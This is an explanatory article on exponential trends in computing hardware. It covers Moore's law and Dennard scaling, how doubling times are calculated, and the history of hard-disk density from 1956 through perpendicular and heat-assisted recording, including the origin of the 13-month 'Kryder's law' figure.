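# Doubling times in computing hardware: 3D graphics, hard disks, and how far such trends generalise

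## What a doubling time measures

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Other parts of the computer have also had exponential trends, some faster than Moore's law and some slower. An exponential trend is growth by a roughly constant percentage each year. It is usually described by its doubling time, which is the number of years a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate.

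Long records exist for several kinds of hardware besides the processor. A hard disk uses a head on a moving arm to read and write data as tiny magnetised spots on spinning platters. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with many small arithmetic units working in parallel. Engineers first designed it to draw images, and AI developers now use it to train and run their models. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is a computer's working memory and holds each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The doubling time for each of these devices depends on which of its properties one measures.

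### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, was originally interested in cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the price of the silicon and its package. But a more complicated chip is more likely to contain a random defect that ruins it, so beyond some point the cost per component rises. In any given year, a certain number of components per chip minimises that cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970.

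Moore drew a trend line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an entry on the origin of Moore's law. The number of components per chip that minimised the cost of each component had roughly doubled every year, and extending the line another decade gave 65,000 components in 1975.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth in components per chip into its causes. Doubling every year since 1959 would have multiplied the component count of the most complex chips by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant covering the chip with working components instead of isolation and wiring. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four.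 Without it, he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore predicted the new pace correctly, but the slowdown came almost at once, earlier than he expected, and actual component counts ended up below his forecast. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, explains that Moore was counting on charge-coupled devices, a new kind of memory chip, to deliver the last gains from clever design. Those chips failed commercially because natural background radiation caused errors in them.

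Mollick argues that Moore's law is a series of different laws under one name. In 1965 Moore counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he used the most complex chip for sale. By the early 1980s people in the industry treated the curve as a rule about DRAM, and later about microprocessors. In a popular version, chip performance, rather than the number of components, doubles every 18 months.

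As a matter of definitions this seems right, though the microprocessor version has held up well over a long stretch. The largest commercial chips went from 2,300 transistors in 1971 to 8 billion in 2015, or 41% growth a year, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, an entry for the law's fiftieth anniversary. (The 1971 chip is an Intel processor and the 2015 chip is an Nvidia GPU, so even this comparison changes the kind of device along the way.)

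### Dennard scaling, and why clocks stopped getting faster

A count of transistors implies nothing about how fast they run. For about three decades more transistors did bring more speed, and the reason is a set of rules from Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Dennard scaling means shrinking every dimension of a transistor by some factor κ and lowering the voltage by the same factor. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical κ for one generation of chips and works through what follows for logic gates, the small groups of transistors that compute simple functions:

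- The same area holds κ² as many gates, about twice as many.
- Each gate switches κ times as fast, so the clock that paces the chip can run 40% faster.
- The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Capacitance falls by κ and voltage squared by κ², so the energy falls by κ³, to about 36% of its old value.

When a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor of κ, the number of gates per unit of area rises by κ², the clock speed rises by κ, and the energy per switch falls by κ³. Power per unit of area is the product of these three quantities, so it changes by a factor of κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1. A new generation of chips therefore had twice the gates and a faster clock, but gave off no more heat per square millimetre than the old one.

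The rules require the voltage to keep falling, but around 2005 it no longer could. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage. If designers lower the supply voltage but not the threshold, the transistor gets slower. If they lower the threshold too, the current leaking through transistors that are meant to be off grows exponentially. Shrinking the transistor does not help, because the physical quantity that governs this leakage depends on temperature, not size. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found that supply voltage had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation. With the voltage constant and clock speeds still rising 40% per generation, the product above becomes κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ², and heat per unit of area doubles with each generation.

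Chipmakers had little room to increase power further. Horowitz and colleagues show that clock speeds had been doubling each generation, well above the 40% increase that Dennard's rules allow for, and that power density had already risen 30-fold. Air can cool a chip only up to about 130 watts. The National Research Council reports that processor performance on standard test programs improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and more slowly afterwards, and that clock speeds stalled.

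Transistor counts kept rising anyway, because chipmakers gave up on faster clocks and put several slower processors on each chip. The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law needed Dennard scaling, since a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise melt. That describes the decades before 2005 well but is too strong as a general rule. Still, using several processors only delayed the power problem. Even at a constant clock speed, power density rises by a factor of κ per generation if the voltage is fixed, and the National Research Council expected these chips to reach a power limit of their own within a few years. In 2004, the trend in component counts was therefore a reliable basis for predicting future component counts, but not the speed of a single program.

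### Growth rates and doubling times

Suppose a quantity grows by a fraction g each year. After t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^t. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time T:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), and in reverse, g = 2^(1/T) − 1

With only two data points, the annual growth rate is (end value / start value)^(1/years) − 1. An increase from 2,300 transistors to 8 billion over 44 years is a factor of about 3.5 million. The 44th root of that is 1.41, so the annual growth rate is 41%.

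| Annual growth | Doubling time (years) | Growth over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 5.3 | 3.7× |
| 25% | 3.1 | 9.3× |
| 41% | 2.0 | 31× |
| 60% | 1.5 | 110× |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024× |

Modest-looking differences in growth rate become large over time, as the right-hand column shows. Raising annual growth from 41% to 60% shortens the doubling time by half a year and more than triples the result after a decade.

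A fall in price must be converted to a growth rate before calculating a doubling time. If the price of a gigabyte falls by a fraction d in a year, a dollar buys 1/(1 − d) times as many gigabytes. With a 30% annual fall, a dollar buys 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many each year, which is 43% growth and a doubling time of 1.9 years. Treating the 30% as the growth rate gives 2.6 years instead. This mistake is easy to make with hard disks because storage analysts often quote the Kryder rate, the annual percentage fall in the price of a gigabyte of disk storage.

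When performance and price both rise, performance per dollar grows by the growth factor for performance divided by the growth factor for price. If a chip line gets 60% faster and 15% more expensive each year, its performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.60/1.15 = 1.39, or 39% a year. Subtracting the percentages would give 45%, which is too high.

A trend estimated from two endpoints is unreliable because one unusual product at either end can change the result. The standard alternative is to plot the logarithm of every value against its date and fit a straight line. Steady percentage growth adds the same amount to the logarithm each year, so it appears as a straight line, and a regression finds the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to the points. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the model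 Y = αe^(βt), which becomes ln Y = ln α + βt. The doubling time is ln 2 / β and annual growth is e^β − 1, so a slope β of 0.344 means growth of 41% a year.

The slope β has a margin of error σ, which produces an error of approximately (ln 2 / β²) × σ in the doubling time. Because β² is in the denominator, the same error in the slope makes the doubling time much less precise for slow trends than for fast ones. An error of 0.02 in the slope changes the doubling time by about 0.1 years when annual growth is 41%, and by about 0.8 years when it is 14%.

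### Four choices that change the answer

Even with perfect data and correct arithmetic, two people can get different doubling times for the same device. The largest differences tend to come from measuring different quantities. In Moore's 1975 figures for a single set of chips, for example, the component count doubled every year from 1959 to 1975. Chip area doubled every 3.7 years, so components per unit of area doubled every 1.4 years, and the part of that density gain due to finer lines doubled every 3.2 years.

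Hard disks can also be measured in several ways. Density is the number of bits per square inch of platter. A drive's capacity also depends on how many platters it has, and its price depends on the market as well as the engineering. Speed depends on how fast the platters spin and the arm moves, and it has improved far more slowly than density, as the Computer History Museum notes. Among NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic speed has doubled more than twice as often as the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

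A doubling time also depends on which products are included. The chart in Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) shows only the highest transistor count of each year, which is a reasonable measure of what manufacturers could build but a poor measure of what most people used. Del Sozzo and colleagues ran regressions on both the top GPU of each year and all data-centre models together. Launch prices doubled every 3.4 years for the top GPUs, against 5.0 years for all models. Arithmetic speed also grew faster among the top GPUs, but their speed per dollar grew two to three percentage points a year more slowly because their prices rose so steeply. A series of best products can therefore overstate progress in speed and understate progress in speed per dollar. Neither regression weights models by sales, so the average unit sold could have followed a different trend from both.

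Manufacturers list peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. The National Research Council sharply criticises peak rate, which it says "gives a computer's speed when it is doing nothing". There is still a decent case for using it, because no common benchmark covers every GPU from 2007 to 2025 and peak figures exist for all of them. If programs always reach the same fraction of the peak, such as 40%, the listed figures overstate speed but still give the correct doubling time, because multiplying by a constant shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope.

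Peak speed and delivered speed have different doubling times when the fraction of the peak that programs reach changes. If peak speed grows by 60% a year while that fraction shrinks by 10% a year, delivered speed grows by 44% a year and doubles every 1.9 years, while peak speed doubles every 1.5. The definition of the peak can also change. Since 2020, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have been able to skip some multiplications by zero, which doubles the theoretical peak when at least two in every group of four numbers are zero. Counting this feature adds roughly ten percentage points to the annual growth rate in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, but users whose numbers lack the pattern get no speedup from it.

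The start and end dates matter most when a trend has changed pace. Moore's two rates, taken at face value, give ten doublings from 1965 to 1975 and five from 1975 to 1985. The average is a doubling every 1.3 years, which is too slow for the first decade and too fast for the second. If the true doubling time had stayed at two years, a forecast for 1995 made in 1985 from this average would have been nearly six times too high. A regression has the same weakness, because it returns a slope whether or not the points lie on one line. Fitting separate lines before and after a break helps, but each line then rests on fewer points, so its slope is less certain, and the analyst has to decide where the break falls.

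## Hard-disk density from 1956 to 2010

The areal density of hard disks, the number of bits per square inch of platter, was 2,000 in the first drive, IBM's RAMAC of 1956, and Toshiba reached a trillion in 2015. The Computer History Museum's *2014*, an entry on the first drives at that density, puts the average growth at 41% a year, the same as for transistor counts. But the rate changed several times, from about 50% a year at first to 25% to 30% in the 1970s and 1980s, 60% for most of the 1990s, 100% for a few years around 2000, and 30% to 40% after that.

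### How a disk stores a bit

A platter has a thin magnetic coating made of tiny grains, each a small permanent magnet that can point in either of two directions. The write head is an electromagnet that floats just above the spinning surface. Current through its coil magnetises the passing grains one way, and reversing the current magnetises them the other way. This leaves a string of magnetised regions along a circular track. The drive reads the data by detecting where the direction reverses.

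Areal density is bits per inch along a track multiplied by tracks per inch of radius. RAMAC had 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch. By 1971 IBM's 3330 drive had 4,040 bits per inch and 192 tracks per inch, or about 780,000 bits per square inch. Bits per inch had risen 40-fold and tracks per inch about tenfold.

*The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000), by the IBM researchers Thompson and Best, describes the basic recipe for raising density. The first step is to halve every dimension: the head, the gap between head and disk, the thickness of the coating and the size of the grains. The disk surface still moves past the head at the same speed. Bits per inch and tracks per inch both double, so density quadruples, and data passes the head twice as fast. The scaled-down design works if the materials behave the same way at the smaller size. Thompson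 and Best thought the industry had stayed close enough to this recipe that a RAMAC engineer could follow a description of a modern drive.

Halving the dimensions also weakens the signal in the read head and cuts each grain to an eighth of its volume. The weak signal was the main obstacle by the end of the 1980s, and the small grains were by the early 2000s.

### Smaller gaps and thinner coatings

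The magnetic field of a bit fades within a distance comparable to the bit's size, so the head has to fly closer as bits get smaller. The spinning disk drags along a film of air that holds the head up. In IBM's 1301 drive of 1962, heads flew about 6 micrometres above the disk. In 2001 White gave the gap as 5 nanometres, about a thousandth of that, above a surface moving at 40 metres per second. Some of the later reduction came from a head shape that IBM introduced with its Sawmill drive in 1990. The air both pushes this kind of head away from the disk and sucks it back, which keeps it stable at a lower height (StorageNewsletter, *History (1990): IBM Sawmill*).

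The magnetic coating also changed. RAMAC's was paint containing particles of iron oxide. Later drives, including IBM's from around 1990, used a thin metal film in which a chromium-rich alloy partly separates the magnetic grains. A film can be much thinner than paint and still give a strong signal. Manufacturers also gradually moved to materials that need a stronger field to reverse their magnetisation. The magnetic energy in a given volume rises roughly as the square of that field, so the bits became more stable.

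These improvements raised density by about 50% a year until 1971. The Computer History Museum gives around 25% a year for the next twenty years, which may be slightly low. *Kryder's Law*, a 2005 *Scientific American* profile of the engineer Mark Kryder, puts density at around 100 million bits per square inch in 1990. Reaching that from 780,000 in 1971 takes growth of 29% a year. Most of the slowdown probably came in the 1980s. *A Quarter Century of Disk File Innovation*, a 1981 IBM history by Harker, Brede and colleagues, reports a gain of almost four orders of magnitude since the first drive. That puts density in 1981 at a little under 20 million bits per square inch, and growth over the previous decade at up to 38% a year.

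### Magnetoresistive heads and the speed-up of the 1990s

Early drives used a single coil for both writing and reading. As a magnetised region passes under the coil, the changing field induces a voltage, and a smaller region induces a smaller voltage. The electronics also pick up more noise, because a faster stream of data requires them to accept a wider range of frequencies. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls quickly as bits shrink.

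A magnetoresistive (MR) head reads with a strip of metal whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. The drive passes a current through the strip and measures the voltage. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, discovered magnetoresistance in 1856. According to the Computer History Museum's entry *1990*, an MR head can produce a much larger signal than a coil of the same size. IBM put an MR reader in a tape drive in 1984 and in the Sawmill disk drive in 1990. The heads still used a coil to write, but engineers could now design the reader and writer separately.

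Drives also got better at interpreting a poor signal. Older electronics detected each pulse separately, which fails when bits are so close that their pulses overlap. Partial-response maximum-likelihood detection, which spread through the industry in the 1990s, samples the signal at regular intervals and finds the sequence of bits most likely to have produced the samples. Error-correcting codes add extra bits that the drive uses to correct misread ones. Together, these methods let a drive work with a noisier signal and therefore with smaller bits. In 2000 Thompson and Best thought better codes and detection could double density once more, but would require more complex circuits and store small records less efficiently.

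Growth rose to about 60% a year. How big a change this was depends on the starting rate. An IBM statement quoted by StorageNewsletter credits MR heads with cutting the doubling time from two and a half years to 18 months, which means going from 32% a year to 59%. The museum's starting rate of 25% corresponds to a doubling time of 3.1 years, so on its figures the pace doubled. (Tom's Hardware also gives 25%, but equates it with doubling every four years. That is what one gets by dividing 100 by 25 and forgetting about compounding.)

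The heads were probably not the only cause of the faster growth in density. Thompson and Best list several other changes that happened at about the same time. Independent suppliers of heads, disks and electronics had appeared and made the market more competitive. Technological leadership had moved to drives with small disks, which took less time to design, and denser chips had made high-performance electronics small enough to fit in them. They also suggest that density grew faster because IBM had chosen to compete through technology, and that it might have grown more slowly in a normal market. Because these changes coincided, the density figures cannot show how much each one contributed.

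In 1997 IBM introduced giant magnetoresistive (GMR) heads, which contain very thin magnetic layers separated by a non-magnetic metal. One layer's magnetization is fixed, while another's turns with the field of the bit below. The resistance is lowest when the two point the same way. It changes several times more than in a simple MR strip, so the head can detect the weaker fields of smaller bits.

### How fast density grew around 2000

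Density growth peaked at about 100% a year. White called the 2001 rate, "over 100% per year", the highest ever. *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (Grochowski and Halem, 2003) plots every IBM drive since RAMAC on a curve whose annual growth rate rises from 25% to 60% and then to 100%, and marks the first MR and GMR heads.

The period of peak growth was probably short, though the sources disagree about its dates. Semiconductor Digest's *Hard disk-drive technology revolutionizes processing* (2004) reports that density grew 100% a year throughout the second half of the 1990s. That would have multiplied density by 32 in five years, but Thompson and Best, writing at IBM in 2000, put growth at the time at tenfold every five years. Semiconductor Digest also reports that growth had dropped to 30% a year over the three years before September 2004, whereas Grochowski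 and Halem still gave 100% as the current rate in 2003.

The density figures suggest that annual doubling ended early. Drives held about 10 billion bits per square inch in 2000, and Seagate began shipping drives with 110 billion in 2005, an average increase of 62% a year. If density doubled annually for even part of that time, it must have grown much more slowly for the rest. Most of this evidence fits a peak of three or four years that started around the introduction of GMR heads and ended in about 2001.

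### The thermal limit and perpendicular recording

By then the magnetic grains were becoming too small to be stable. Each bit covers a few hundred grains, and because they lie at random positions, the edges of the bit are ragged and add noise to the signal. Engineers can limit this noise by shrinking the grains along with the bits, but a grain with an eighth of the volume needs only an eighth of the energy to flip. Below a certain size, heat alone is enough to flip a grain, and the disk gradually loses its data. This is called the superparamagnetic limit.

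Thompson and Best expected simple scaling to reach its limit at about 40 billion bits per square inch. They thought engineers could reach between 100 and 200 billion by also using materials that resist magnetic reversal more strongly, better codes, and squarer bits. Drives in 2000 had 16 times as many bits per inch along each track as tracks per inch. Lowering this ratio to four would allow grains about twice as wide for the same noise.

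The estimate was about right. In 2005, when drives stored 110 billion bits per square inch, conventional recording was running into trouble with unstable bits. There had been good reason to doubt any such estimate. As Thompson and Best admit, earlier authors had predicted maximum densities of 2 million, 7 million and 130 million bits per square inch, and the best drives of 2000 stored nearly a hundred times the highest of these.

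Manufacturers had already gained some time in 2001 with a new coating, in which a layer of ruthenium three atoms thick separates two magnetic layers that point in opposite directions and stabilise each other. Growth slowed at about the time the coating arrived, so the coating more plausibly kept the slowdown from being worse. Tom's Hardware counts it among the causes of the 100% growth rate, which seems unlikely given that timing.

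Perpendicular recording was a larger change. Conventional recording magnetises the coating along the track, whereas perpendicular recording magnetises it into or out of the disk. It works best with a somewhat thicker coating, so a grain can have more volume without taking up more of the surface. The head can also produce a stronger field, which allows a material that stores perhaps four times as much energy in the same volume. Thompson and Best estimated that perpendicular recording would increase density two to four times. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* gives a higher figure of almost ten times the conventional limit, which puts the new limit near a trillion bits per square inch.

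Researchers had been trying perpendicular recording since the field's earliest years. In 2000 it was roughly as good as conventional recording but needed very different engineering. Thompson and Best argued that no company could accept the delay of switching while its competitors doubled density every 18 months. That argument no longer applied once conventional recording neared its limit. The first perpendicular drives shipped in 2005, and later ones reached about 300 billion bits per square inch.

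Growth had been about 30% a year before perpendicular recording, and it did not return to its earlier, faster pace afterwards. *Hitachi's Overseas Research on Hard Disk Drive* (2006) described 30% to 40% as sustainable, and Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) reported the same range for the previous three years. Perpendicular recording may still have mattered as much as MR heads did, because without it, growth from 2005 would probably have been much slower than 30%.

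| Period | Main changes | Density growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1956–1971 | Lower-flying heads, thinner coatings | 50% | 1.7 |
| 1971–1990 | Further shrinking of the same design | 25–30% | 2.6–3.1 |
| 1990 to about 1997 | MR heads, metal-film disks, better signal processing | 60% | 1.5 |
| About 1998–2001 | GMR heads | About 100% | 1.0 |
| 2001 to about 2009 | Two-layer coatings, perpendicular recording | 30–40% | 2.1–2.6 |

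### "Kryder's law" and the 13 months

The trend takes its name from the August 2005 Scientific American profile of Mark Kryder, headlined "Kryder's Law". Kryder was then Seagate's chief technology officer and had earlier founded a data-storage research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the article, density had risen 50-million-fold since 1956, from 2,000 to 100 billion bits per square inch, and hard-disk capacity had grown 1,000-fold "inside of a decade and a half". The article also includes forecasts that turned out too optimistic, but it gives no doubling time for density.

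A 50-million-fold increase over 49 years is 25.6 doublings, or one every 1.9 years. A 1,000-fold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, or one every 1.5 years if it took fifteen years.

Disks clearly improved faster than chips only from about 1990 to the early 2000s. The article calls the chips' doubling time of 18 months "a snail's pace", but disks also took 18 months to double in its own fifteen-year figure. Disks look faster in that period only when compared with the two years that transistor counts actually took to double. Over the full 49 years, disks doubled every 1.9 years, a negligible difference from chips. Before 1990 chips were ahead. The component count of the most complex chips doubled every year until 1975, while disks took 1.7 years or more, and then about every two years, while disks took nearly three. After 2001 disks were again no faster than chips.

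Even so, people often quote Kryder's law as a doubling of density every 13 months. An early example is *Hard Disk Storage Deflation* (Friese, Wiley and colleagues, 2008), a set of conference slides from June 2008 that gives the 13-month figure and lists the Scientific American article among its references. In November of that year, Network Computing derived the same figure from the claim that density "increases by a factor of 1,000 every 10.5 years". The arithmetic is correct, since a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, or one every 12.6 months.

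The problem is the figure of 10.5 years, which probably comes from someone reading "a decade and a half" as ten and a half years instead of fifteen. This is a guess, but it explains both the factor of 1,000 and the odd precision of 10.5. The error is large, because doubling every 13 months for fifteen years multiplies density by almost 15,000, not 1,000.

Thirteen months is close to the actual doubling time when growth peaked around 2000, which may be why the figure seemed believable. It was already out of date as a rule for predicting density when the article came out. Network Computing treated it as a target and observed that the industry had not come close to meeting it. The Register (2014) states the law as density more than doubling every two years, which matches the article's long-run figures, while BGR's *This Is What A 5MB Hard Drive Cost In The 1980s* repeats the 13-month figure.

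### Density, capacity and price

Buyers care about a drive's capacity, speed and price. Density affects all three, but none of them improved at exactly the same rate as density.

A manufacturer can trade some of a drive's capacity for speed. Grochowski and Halem list two IBM drives of the same outer size from around 2002. One held 146 gigabytes on 84-millimetre disks spinning 10,000 times a minute, and the other held 36 gigabytes on 70-millimetre disks spinning 15,000 times a minute. The faster drive needed smaller disks because of air drag. The power needed to overcome drag grows with the 4.6th power of the disk's diameter and the 2.8th power of its speed, so spinning 50% faster takes 3.1 times the power at the same diameter, but only 1.3 times with the smaller disks. Grochowski and Halem noted that smaller disks were already reducing the capacity of some drives while density was still rising.

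The rate at which a drive reads data is proportional to bits per inch, rotation speed and disk diameter. Areal density is bits per inch multiplied by tracks per inch, and only the increase in bits per inch raises the data rate. In Grochowski and Halem's data for server drives, the data rate grew by less than 10% a year before 1991 and by about 40% a year afterwards, when areal density was growing by 60% or more.

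Price followed density more closely. If drive prices stay constant, a 60% annual increase in capacity cuts the price per gigabyte by 37.5% a year, and an annual doubling cuts it by 50%. Grochowski and Halem found declines of about this size. Friese and colleagues collected 318 prices of internal drives for personal computers from 1996 to 2008, mostly from magazine advertisements and reviews. After adjusting for inflation, they found that the price per gigabyte fell by 44% a year. A dollar therefore bought 79% more storage each year, doubling every 14 months. So the 13-month rule was nearly right for price-performance in those years, although it was wrong for density.

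The difference arises because the drives themselves became cheaper. In Friese and colleagues' simplest fit, the price of an average-sized drive fell by 16% a year. Combined with the 44% annual fall in price per gigabyte, this implies that the average drive's capacity grew by about 50% a year, which explains about 70% of the decline in price per gigabyte on a logarithmic scale. *BIts per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (DSHR's Blog, 2012) similarly attributes about three quarters of the decline over roughly two decades to density itself. It suggests that the rest came from factories spreading their fixed costs over more drives, better manufacturing methods, and competition that pushed profit margins down to a few percent.

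## Why hard-disk progress slowed after 2010

Hard-disk density grew by 39% a year from 2003 to 2011, but by only 8% a year over the next five years. These figures come from *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017), an IBM study that compared disks with magnetic tape and with flash memory, which holds bits as electric charge in chips. From 2008 to 2016, disk density rose by an average of 14% a year, doubling every 5.2 years, while flash density rose by 33% a year, doubling every 2.4 years. Tape density rose by 21% a year over the same period and by 25% a year over the last three years.

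Hard-disk progress slowed mainly because of the thermal limit that perpendicular recording had postponed in 2005. Prices also began to fall more slowly, partly because of a flood and changes in the market.

### Grain size, heat and the write field

A bit's signal-to-noise ratio rises with the square root of the number of magnetic grains in it, as Plumer, van Ek and Cain explain in *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (2012). A bit with a quarter as many grains has half the ratio. Early drives had thousands of grains per bit, and *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) puts the number in products of that time at about 20. A bit measures 58 by 11 nanometres in IBM's 2017 figures, and has room for only eight to ten grains if each is 9 nanometres wide. With so few grains per bit, engineers could no longer shrink bits much without shrinking the grains too.

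Small grains are less stable. To reverse its direction, a grain has to cross an energy barrier of KV. V is the grain's volume, and K is its anisotropy constant, a measure of how strongly a given volume of the material resists being turned. Heat gives the grain random kicks with a typical energy of kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The average time before a grain flips by itself is

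τ = (1/f₀) × exp(KV / kT)

where f₀, the number of chances to flip each second, is between 10⁹ and 10¹².

Because the ratio KV/kT is in the exponent, small changes in it greatly change how long a grain keeps its magnetisation. At a ratio of 60, the average grain keeps it for between 3.6 million and 3.6 billion years, depending on f₀. At 40, it keeps it for between three days and seven years. Plumer and colleagues give 60 as the minimum for a disk. The minimum is this high, even though data only has to last about ten years, because grains vary in size, and one with two thirds of the average volume has a ratio of only 40.

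A working drive runs at about 340 kelvin (67 °C), where kT is 4.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules. KV must be at least 60 times that, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A grain 9 nanometres wide and 15 nanometres tall has a volume of about 950 cubic nanometres, so K must be at least 3 × 10⁵ joules per cubic metre. Halving every dimension of the grain cuts its volume to an eighth and KV/kT from 60 to 7.5, so the grain flips within about two microseconds. To be as stable as the original, the smaller grain needs a material with eight times the K.

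One such material is an alloy of iron and platinum, which has a K of about 10⁷ joules per cubic metre according to *Thermally induced error* (Evans, Chantrell and colleagues, 2011). By the calculation above, a cube of it only 3 nanometres across would be stable.

Grains with a higher magnetic anisotropy, K, are harder to write to. The field needed to flip a grain is roughly 2K/M, where M is the grain's magnetisation, so eight times the K needs about eight times the field. The strength of a write head's field depends on the material at its tip. Plumer and colleagues report that in the late 1990s manufacturers moved from an alloy that saturates at 1.0 tesla to one that saturates at 2.4 tesla, and then found nothing stronger that they could use. Iron-platinum can need 5 tesla, while heads produce 1 to 2, according to *Graphene Overcoats for Ultra-High Storage Density Magnetic Media* (2019).

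Engineers call this conflict the magnetic recording trilemma. A disk needs small grains for a clean signal, a high K to keep them stable, and a K low enough for the head to write. Perpendicular recording eased the conflict by adding a soft magnetic layer under the coating, which in effect puts the coating inside the gap of the write head, where the field is strongest. Density then rose from 130 to 520 billion bits per square inch in under four years. By 2012, Plumer and colleagues saw the same conflict returning.

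### More tracks and more platters

Until manufacturers could write to harder materials, they had to increase capacity in other ways. One method is shingled recording, in which each new track overlaps the edge of the previous one, like shingles on a roof. The read sensor is narrower than the write head, so it can still read the strip that remains. But rewriting one track damages the next, so the drive has to write large groups of tracks in order. David Rosenthal's *Storage Media Update* (DSHR blog, 2020) describes two ways of dealing with this. Western Digital left the problem to the computer's software, whereas Seagate's drives handled it internally, which made their speed less predictable. Shingling is a one-time gain because once the remaining strip is as narrow as the sensor can read, further progress again needs smaller bits.

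Another method is to put more platters in the drive. Fontana and colleagues show that when capacity rose from 4 to 10 terabytes, the number of platters rose from four to seven or eight. Extra platters therefore multiplied capacity by 1.75 to 2, while greater capacity per platter multiplied it by only 1.25 to 1.4. Adding platters costs more than raising density, because the manufacturer must pay for each extra platter and usually two more heads. The height of the case also limits how many platters fit. Fontana and colleagues thought the industry might double capacity once more this way, with difficulty.

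Helium made room for some of the extra platters. Air drags on the spinning platters and shakes the arms that carry the heads. Helium is about a seventh as dense, so in a sealed drive filled with it, the platters can be thinner and closer together and the motor needs less power. Manufacturers get these gains only once, when they replace the air.

### Heat-assisted magnetic recording

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) addresses the trilemma by briefly heating the grains as the drive writes to them. A magnetic material becomes easier to magnetise as it warms, and at its Curie temperature it stops being a permanent magnet. The drive can therefore use iron-platinum grains, which are very stable when cold, and still write to them.

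SMARTmania's *Kolik dat se ještě vejde na pevný disk?*, a Czech article from November 2026, describes how this works in Seagate's drives, which use heat to write data but not to read it. A tiny laser in the head shines on a metal antenna, which concentrates the energy on a spot a few tens of nanometres wide and heats it to about 430 °C. At that temperature, the head's magnetic field is strong enough to set the magnetic direction of the grains. The grains cool within a few billionths of a second as the disk carries them away.

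Unlike helium or shingling, HAMR allows several further rounds of shrinking, but it has its own limit because a grain close to its Curie temperature is only weakly magnetic. In the formula that Evans and colleagues use, a material with a Curie temperature of 750 kelvin has about a sixth of its full magnetisation at 740 kelvin. The head's field then acts only weakly on the grain, and random thermal motion leaves some grains magnetised in the wrong direction when they cool. Evans and colleagues calculate a maximum density of 15 to 20 trillion bits per square inch, or 14 to 18 times the density IBM recorded for 2016.

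That calculation assumes one grain per bit, which would require a patterned disk, where the manufacturer forms each bit as a separate magnetic island. Islands are larger than ordinary grains, so at a trillion bits per square inch they would be stable even in a fairly soft material. But the head has to reverse its field in about a nanosecond, exactly in time with the passing islands, and Plumer and colleagues expected small variations in rotation speed to make it miss some. Even without that problem, patterning without heat could reach only 2 to 3 trillion bits per square inch, the stability limit given in *Bit Patterned Magnetic Recording* (2015).

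HAMR took much longer to arrive than its developers expected. Seagate was already working on it in 2005, but in 2015 *Heat assisted magnetic recording of bit patterned media beyond 10 Tb/in²* described the first fully functional drive as very recent. It gave the drive's endurance as more than 1,000 hours of writing, or about six weeks of continuous use, whereas data-centre drives have to run for years. According to the 2014 roadmap, HAMR still needed an efficient and robust antenna, a low-noise magnetic film and a surface that could survive the heat. The disk's protective layer has to withstand 700 to 800 kelvin. In 2016 Rosenthal reported on the DSHR blog that the industry seemed to be preparing to delay the technology again, and in 2020 he wrote that it had been imminent for a decade.

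### The slowdown in density and price

Fontana and colleagues list the industry's total shipments and revenue for each year. Dividing by the number of drives gives the average capacity and price of a drive, in the last two columns here:

| Year | Density (billion bits per square inch) | Price per gigabyte | Average capacity (gigabytes) | Average price of a drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 380 | $0.272 | 231 | $63 |
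| 2010 | 635 | $0.100 | 506 | $51 |
| 2012 | 750 | $0.100 | 659 | $65 |
| 2014 | 900 | $0.061 | 973 | $59 |
| 2016 | 1,100 | $0.039 | 1,631 | $63 |

The average drive cost the same in 2016 as in 2008, so the whole fall in price per gigabyte came from higher capacity. Higher density accounts for a little over half of that increase on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from extra platters and a shift towards larger drives.

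The Kryder rate, the annual fall in the price of a gigabyte, was 39% from 2008 to 2010, zero for the next two years, and 21% from 2012 to 2016. In 2014 The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* reported Rosenthal's conclusion that disk storage cost about seven times what it would have if the pre-2010 rate had continued. Rosenthal based this on a chart by Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz. The IBM data show a similar gap. At the 44% annual fall that Friese and colleagues measured for 1996 to 2008, a gigabyte that cost ten cents in 2010 would have cost one cent in 2014, but the actual price was six cents.

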